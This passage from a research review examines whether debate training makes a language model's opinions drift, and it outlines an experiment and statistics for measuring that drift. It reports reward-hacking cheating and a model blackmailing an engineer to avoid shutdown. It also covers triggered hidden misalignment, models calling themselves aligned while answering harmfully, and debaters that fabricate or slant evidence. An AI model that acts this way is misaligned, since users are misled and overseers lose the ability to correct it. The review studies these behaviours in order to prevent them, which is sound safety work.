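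Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on persuasive text from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and others try to talk them out of it. The researchers trained Qwen-2-7B on about 24,000 posts with replies that were both persuasive and toxic. In some runs, they added an instruction such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" to the training prompts. After training, when prompted without the instruction, the models from these runs wrote less toxic replies than models trained normally, and a judge model rated their replies slightly more persuasive.

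The prompts that brought out the most toxicity before training also tended to reduce it most afterwards, with a correlation of 0.69. But small differences in wording can matter. In a maths task, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's tendency to agree with wrong answers, but that replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

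### How a debate prompt compares

Telling a debater to argue against congestion charges explains why its speech takes that side, much as "You always speak in Spanish" explains why an answer is in Spanish. Current models already argue almost any side on request, so if the pattern that Wichers and colleagues found carries over, naming the side in the prompt should work well against slant, though nobody has tested this.

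A debate prompt explains less about how the model argues than about which side it takes. If judges reward exaggeration, an instruction to oppose congestion charges does not explain why the model learns to exaggerate. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the prosecutor's prompt even asked for honesty, so it could not explain the fabrications.

A developer could tell the debater to exaggerate whenever it helps. This inoculation might keep exaggeration out of ordinary conversations, but it would probably produce more of it in debates, where the judge needs reliable arguments. Inoculation is better suited to traits that a developer can tolerate during training but never wants afterwards, and a company that trains debaters for oversight intends to use them in debates after training.

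Inoculation also doesn't necessarily confine everything a model learns from the training examples to the role. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The prompt, which described malice but not insecure coding, prevented the broad misalignment that such training can cause. However, the models still wrote insecure code when the prompt was absent.

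### Traits that return with the right cue

A trait that seems to have gone may still appear when a conversation resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, and found it after several treatments that seemed to work. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mix of ordinary conversations and insecure code, with code making up 20% of the examples. The model then gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual test questions, but to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string.

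Later training on good behaviour helped more but did not completely remove the misalignment. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, GPT-4o passed the usual tests. With the Python prompt, however, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without it.

Inoculated models can be especially sensitive to such cues. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on ordinary examples mixed with 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as a favourite composer. Their inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked the models their names, using the answer format from the 90 examples. Models trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31% of the time, while seven of the ten inoculated models did so 1% of the time or less. When the researchers restored the inoculation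 prompt, the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often produced the same answer.

The results varied a lot between runs, and with a different inoculation prompt the behaviour returned only under very similar instructions. Still, a debate-trained model could have the same problem. A user who says "don't argue a side, just tell me what you think" might make it argue like a debater again, because the request shares several words with a role prompt.

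Persona-preserving regularisation can produce the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues also used it to tie harmful behaviour to a random code in the system prompt. Llama gave misaligned answers 61.3% of the time with the code and 4.6% without it. A behaviour confined to a role can therefore still appear whenever something evokes that role.

### Refinements of inoculation

Training a model on text it wrote itself is one of two changes to inoculation that reduce these hidden traits without reliably removing them. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set. With the exact inoculation prompt present, GPT-4.1's answers to other questions were misaligned about 22% of the time after training on Qwen's text and 12% after training on its own. Prompts that only resembled the inoculation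 prompt no longer had any effect when GPT-4.1 was trained on its own text. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 considerably but not Qwen3-32B.

Including the reasoning behind each answer in the training text also reduced conditional misalignment but did not eliminate it. Reinforcement learning normally has both features, since the model learns from its own outputs and may reason before it answers. Debaters trained this way might therefore be less prone to conditional misalignment than debaters trained to imitate other people's speeches.

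However, inoculation can fail in reinforcement learning. In their programming experiment, Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with a prompt that described the loophole and allowed the model to use it. The trained model still cheated 23% of the time with no system prompt and 39% of the time when told not to cheat. The rates varied widely between runs, and most of the accuracy gain from training disappeared. The prompt may have helped the model find an exploit that it would otherwise have found later or not at all.

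### When training stays narrow

Training often affects a model's behaviour less broadly than developers want. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that attempts to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models often change their behaviour only in narrow contexts. If deliberate efforts to change a model's character often have such limited effects, a debate exercise might well leave the opinions it expresses outside the debate unchanged.

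Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give examples of both narrow and broad learning in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on scenarios so close to the test did little to improve behaviour in a broader audit.

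After training on about 3 million tokens of conversations in which it advised people about their ethical dilemmas, the model did as well on the test as after training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The model trained on advice also did better on the broader audit. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AI systems also reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

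Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining why an action is right often works better than only demonstrating it. Debate speeches consist largely of reasons, so they are harder to dismiss as narrow training. A thousand well-argued speeches against congestion charges might change a model's views more than a thousand one-word answers. But in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, the assistant gave advice as its own judgement, while a debater gives reasons in a role and, under balanced assignment, gives just as many for the other side.

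Their results also suggest that the effects of training can be tied to a named character. In one of the dilemmas, Claude misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Models trained on the documents about Claude's principles gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A debate-trained model might likewise attribute fair-minded views to the assistant but give a more one-sided answer when asked for its own.

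How far the effects of debate training spread may also depend on what the model learned beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different sets of principles, then fine-tuned them identically, and the models ended up with different values. The same debate training at two companies could therefore change only one model's answer to the commuter.

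## How to check a debate-trained model for drift

Drift matters most when a developer relies on debate training to make a model honest. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what such a developer would have to show. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for instance by producing false results. The developer trains the agent through debate and then argues in four steps:

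1. Training has reached a point where neither debater could do better by changing its strategy.
2. At that point, the agent gives wrong answers at most a small share of the time.
3. The share of wrong answers stays below a fixed limit while the company uses the agent.
4. An agent that makes so few errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Drift would break the third step of the argument, that good behaviour in the debate game carries over once the model is in use. Buhl and colleagues support this step with continued training. After release, the company keeps using debates to check the agent's answers and actions, and regularly retrains it with the same reward. They ask for evidence that the company has set up this process correctly, for example that it updates the agent often enough. They call the whole argument "not strong with current techniques".

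Continued training can correct only the answers that debates check. A company that put debate-trained weights into a public chatbot probably wouldn't hold a debate about every reply to a commuter. Buhl and colleagues also define honesty as giving correct answers and exclude questions that involve value judgements, so their argument doesn't cover whether cities should charge drivers. Further debates would also give the model more training in advocacy, which could add to any drift in the answers they don't check.

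A debater can argue for the right verdict and still slant what the judge learns, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show with a mathematical model in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In their model, a debater can bias its claims slightly without hurting its chances of winning, and the information this reveals about a separate question can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. For example, a debater could use accurate figures to win a debate about whether a charge reduced traffic, but pick the ones that make charges look attractive. Testing a model's accuracy therefore can't replace checking its opinions.

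*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for paying too little attention to risks over a system's whole life. For drift, this means running the check before release and again after each major round of retraining.

### An experiment to measure drift

A direct test would train copies of one chat model in four ways and compare what they say outside debates.

| Training | Which side the model argues |
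|---|---|
| One-sided | The same side of a question every time, after a coin toss |
| Balanced | Each side of every question equally often |
| Self-chosen | The side the original model prefers |
| Neutral control | None, because it learns factual descriptions of the same subjects |

Each kind of training needs one version with a role prompt in the training examples and one without, which makes eight conditions. To keep the speeches the same in both versions, the researchers could have the original model write them under a role prompt and have a judge pick the winners. They would then fine-tune one copy of the model on the winning speeches with the role prompt included, and another on the same speeches with only the question. In the control, the role prompt would name a job that doesn't involve arguing a side, such as encyclopaedia writer.

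Reinforcement learning needs a separate experiment because the model needs some kind of instruction telling it which side to argue before it speaks. That experiment would also be worth running because theory predicts that reinforcement learning mostly spreads habits of persuasion.

All the conditions need the same amount of training at the same learning rate. Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the learning rate for debate that they used for the solver alone, to keep training stable with two roles. A model trained at a lower learning rate might drift less for that reason alone.

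Assigning sides by coin toss helps separate drift from other changes. Suppose the model is assigned to argue against congestion charges and for school uniforms. If training makes it more likely to agree with any proposal, it will move away from its assigned side on the first question and towards it on the second, so the two effects roughly cancel. Reversing every side in half of the training runs removes most of the remaining effect. The coin toss also keeps the assigned sides from forming a consistent ideology. A consistent slant spread widely in Graham and colleagues' economics experiment, so a firm planning to train a model with such a slant would need an extra condition in which every assigned side comes from one political camp.

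If the model will argue sides it chooses itself, the researchers should record the original model's choices before training and use those same sides throughout. They should ask for these choices without describing a judge, because Carro and colleagues found that models often switch sides to suit the judge.

The test questions should cover topics the model debated, related topics and unrelated ones. One way is to pair related questions, such as one on congestion charges and one on fuel taxes, and toss a coin to decide which question in each pair the model debates. The unrelated questions could be about music or zoos.

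A fourth group repeats these questions in prompts that resemble a debate, because a change can appear only in such prompts, as in conditional misalignment. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) offers a way to choose them. The researchers trained models with an invented word in the system prompt, then tested prompts without that word, such as "You are an AI assistant in sandbox mode." All three of these prompts increased misalignment. The researchers found the cue words by asking trained models for synonyms of the invented word. Testers could similarly ask a debate-trained model for synonyms of "debater" and build prompts from the most common answers.

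### What to measure

Forced choices are the most precise measure. The model must choose "agree" or "disagree", and the researchers read the probability of each answer instead of sampling one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this because it removes the randomness of individual answers, and advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce that randomness. At a temperature of zero, a model always gives its most likely answer, so a shift from 49% to 51% agreement would look like a complete reversal, and a shift from 55% to 95% would not show.

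Open answers are closer to what a user would read. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), models write at most 50 words on a political issue without being asked directly for their opinion. Three judge models rate each answer's stance on a five-point scale without being told who wrote it, and the median rating is the score. Several judges are better than one because a judge can be consistent with itself but differ from others. Schreiber and Goldstein found that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of answers the same score when it rated them again, but agreed only moderately with GPT-4.1-mini.

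To measure confidence, researchers can ask the model for ratings from 0 to 100 and count how many fall near 0 or 100. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, show why this measure needs a control. They had GPT-4o answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different characters, on a scale from 0 to 5. Training on insecure code raised the share of answers at 0 or 5 from 19% to 73%, but training on secure code also raised it, to 48%. Both kinds of training also made repeated answers to the same question less stable.

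Testing for unprompted advocacy requires the neutral version of APE, with simulated users who start out on either side of each claim. Wei and colleagues' direct-ask and in-role tests would show how the model judges its own debate claims if researchers added genuine evidence, to check whether the model had merely become more likely to answer "true".

Finally, researchers can use internal probes to look for changes that don't show in the model's answers. They should fit a new probe to each trained model, because training can move the activations that an old probe reads. Truth probes suit factual claims, such as the claim that a charge reduced traffic. Pradhan and colleagues' probe for the side a model picks is better suited to opinions.

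Running all six measures throughout training would take a lot of resources. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) uses a less demanding check that could serve as an early warning. It tracks how much the model's probabilities for the tokens in a fixed set of responses change between checkpoints. A developer could apply this check to the original model's everyday answers to contested questions, and run all six measures if the probabilities began to change.

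### How many answers the test needs

Since every copy starts from the same model, the "before" scores cancel out of the formula for drift. What remains is the difference between the trained debater and the trained control. Suppose the control agrees with a set of claims 50% of the time, and the researchers want to be able to detect a debater that agrees 55% of the time. The number of independent answers they need from each is

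$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{\delta^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two agreement rates and $\delta$ is the difference between them. Setting $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ limits false alarms to 5%, and $z_\beta = 0.84$ gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Each $p(1-p)$ is at most 0.25, so

$$n \approx \frac{2.80^2 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

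Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 390 answers from each model, but a 2-point difference would take about 9,800. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes this kind of calculation.

Ten answers to the same question about congestion charges are not ten independent answers. *GYROval* (2026) gives the usual correction from survey research, which multiplies the required number by

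$$1 + \rho(m - 1)$$

where $m$ is the number of answers per question and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same question. With ten answers per question and a correlation of one third, the factor is 4. The researchers would then need 6,280 answers, spread over 628 questions. If they instead collected 1,570 answers from 157 questions, these would be worth only about 390 independent ones. Different wordings of one question also belong together. On one reading benchmark, Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error.

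Comparing the two models question by question makes the test much cheaper. If the researchers use answer probabilities, Miller's formula becomes

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\omega^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' scores. If each model's scores range evenly from 0 to 1 and the two sets have a correlation of 0.5, then $\omega^2 = 1/12$ and about 262 questions are enough. (Miller's own example gives 1/9 under these assumptions, but the variances and covariance it lists give 1/12.) Pradhan and colleagues used 220 contested questions, so a set of this size is realistic.

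The full design has six debate conditions, six measures and four groups of questions, which makes 144 comparisons with the control. With a 5% false-alarm rate, about seven of them would look significant by chance. The researchers should therefore name one main comparison in advance and apply a stricter standard to the rest.

### Why more answers don't replace more training runs

Two training runs with the same recipe can produce models with different views, because chance affects the adapter's starting numbers and the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines both. If the researchers train $R$ models per condition and collect $n$ independent answers from each, the variance of the condition's average is

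$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{answer}}^2}{Rn}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\sigma_{\text{answer}}$ the standard deviation of single answers. Collecting more answers shrinks only the second term.

Suppose agreement varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 1,570 answers from each model, a comparison of one debater and one control has a standard error of 4.6 points, almost as large as the 5-point drift the researchers want to detect. A million answers from each model would reduce the error only to 4.2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drift, they would need about eight runs per condition, or 64 for the whole design. If the standard deviation between runs were 1 point, about three runs per condition would be enough.

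Nobody knows how much debate-trained models vary from one training run to another, and evidence from other kinds of training is mixed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed of a language model's fine-tuning produced about twice as much variation as sampling did. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports a ratio of 3.2 for image generators. Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 open models became significantly misaligned with one of two seeds but not the other. However, five runs in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* gave very similar results in the one setting tested. The sensible first step is to train several neutral controls, measure how much they differ, and then decide how many runs to do.

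The analysis should also treat each run as a single observation. Pooling the answers from eight runs would make them look like thousands of independent results. Standard corrections for grouped answers can fail when there are few groups. *GYROval* reports a false-alarm rate of 8% to 12%, instead of 5%, for panels of 11 to 20 models.

### How the measures can mislead

A model may agree that cities should charge drivers and agree that they should not. Researchers should therefore ask about both claims, with the answer options in both orders, and average the results. They should keep questions on which the original model contradicts itself, because weakly held views are probably the easiest to change.

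Refusals make drift harder to measure. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested models on questions about hazardous knowledge and found that they often refused to answer in their own words but almost never refused when told to pick a letter from A to D. A forced choice can therefore produce an opinion that the model would decline to give in its own words. Open questions avoid this but can leave few answers to score. In a pilot for *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), 527 of 700 answers were refusals and the judges disagreed about how to classify another 28, which left 145 to score. At that rate, getting 1,570 usable answers would take about 7,600 prompts.

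Changing how the user raises a topic can reduce refusals. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports that Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of conversations where the user asked for its opinion. When the user argued a position instead, every model tested refused in at most 1% of conversations. But arguing also puts pressure on the model to agree, so its answer is less likely to be its own view.

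Training can also change how often a model refuses. When Slocum and colleagues asked about recent events, the original model declined half the time, often saying that the event was too recent for it to know about. The models trained on false claims declined 20% of the time. If researchers score only the answers, they compare the models on different sets of questions. Researchers should report refusals separately and compare views on questions that both models answered.

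A model might also recognise a survey as a test and answer more cautiously than in ordinary use. The control removes this effect only if both models recognise tests equally often, and debate training could change that by giving a model practice at pleasing a judge. To reduce this risk, researchers can hide the question in an everyday task, as Slocum and colleagues did when they had a model program an oven. For example, they could ask for a letter to the council about traffic and score whether it recommends a charge. If the letters shift but the survey answers don't, the letters better indicate what users will see.

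Asking the model whether training has changed it is even less reliable. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They then asked each model whether it better fitted a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. They also collected ten answers to each of 350 other questions and counted how often at least one of the ten was harmful.

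| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Worst of ten answers was harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, bad medical and extreme sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |

The models in the last three rows described themselves as aligned every time and disowned their harmful answers. Given one of its own answers beside an alternative, the insecure-code model recognised its own 97% of the time when the answer was harmless but 14% when it was very harmful. A preliminary analysis of the models' activations suggests that they represent harmful behaviour and self-assessment almost independently. A debate-trained model could likewise describe itself as balanced while giving the commuter a one-sided answer.

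All six models also looked worse over ten answers than over one. Unprompted advocacy may be rare, so it is worth collecting several answers to each question when testing for it, as long as the same number is collected from the control.

### Matching the response to the result

| Result | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Views move towards the assigned side, but only after one-sided training | Repeated arguing changes the view | Balance the sides or let the model choose |
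| Balanced training moves views towards indifference | Arguing the disfavoured side weakens the view | Let the model choose, and watch for rising confidence |
| Views move less when training includes the role prompt | The prompt accounts for part of the speeches | Keep the prompt in every training example |
| Every kind of debate training makes answers pushier or more certain | Both sides share a habit | Regularise towards the original model or use a separate adapter |
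| Views move only in prompts that resemble a debate | Similar prompts evoke the role | Use a separate adapter or don't deploy the debater's weights |
| Views stay the same, but the model accepts more false claims | Its judgement of evidence has worsened | Don't deploy the debater's weights where users rely on its facts |
| The control changes as much as the debaters | Fine-tuning in general is the cause | Train less or mix in more ordinary examples |

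Researchers have tested most of these responses, but none of them on the opinions of a debate-trained model.

| Response | What researchers tested it on | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced sides | Economics answers that present both sides, without debates | Much less drift than from slanted answers in GPT-4.1 |
| Self-chosen sides | Debates between models with no debate training | Better verdicts in some pairs, with no measure of drift |
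| Role prompt kept in training | Goblins, flattery, cheating and short reasoning | Narrower learning when the prompt is far from the default persona |
| Regularisation | Those four behaviours and emergent misalignment | Less spread, sometimes with slower learning |
| Separate adapters | Searching for information and answering from it | Better final performance, with no measure of views |
| Debater's weights not deployed | No direct test | No drift in the deployed model unless it trains on the debater's text |

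How well regularisation suits a debater depends on which examples the developer applies it to. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, penalised the model for departing from its original behaviour on the training examples. This prevented broad misalignment, but the model struggled to learn an arithmetic task that differed greatly from its earlier behaviour. In debate training, this penalty would discourage the speeches the developer wants. Zhao and colleagues' persona regulariser avoids much of the problem because it applies to conversations without a system prompt.

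Kaczér and colleagues got their best results by mixing in carefully chosen ordinary examples. For each example they calculated

$$\frac{\bar{L}_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{orig}}}{L_{\text{orig}} + \varepsilon}$$

where $L_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's average loss on the answer, $\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents very low losses from dominating. A high score means that the misaligned models find the answer much less likely than the original does. They added the highest-scoring examples after removing refusals, which had made the models less coherent. Randomly chosen examples protected less well. A developer could adapt this method by training a few one-sided debaters just to find the everyday answers they have become least likely to give, and mixing those answers into the real debate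 training.

If the model's views shift only under debate-like prompts, the developer needs to weaken its response to those prompts while preserving its ability to debate. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a related remedy for models trained with inoculation prompts, which is to train the model to give its normal answers even when the inoculation prompt is used again. A debate model still has to respond to its exact role prompt, so the developer would have to limit this training to similar prompts and exclude the role prompt itself.

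Separate adapters may be worth using even if there is no drift. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), one model learned both to search for information and to write answers from it. A shared adapter did slightly better early in training, but separate adapters did better by the end.

Switching off the debater's adapter in ordinary conversation also removes anything useful the model learned from debating. Buhl and colleagues' argument depends on deploying the model that debate has made honest, and Kenton and colleagues' solver learned its mathematics in debates. A developer who wants those benefits in everyday answers has to deploy the debate-trained weights. It should test the exact model it plans to release, since another training run with the same method may have drifted differently.
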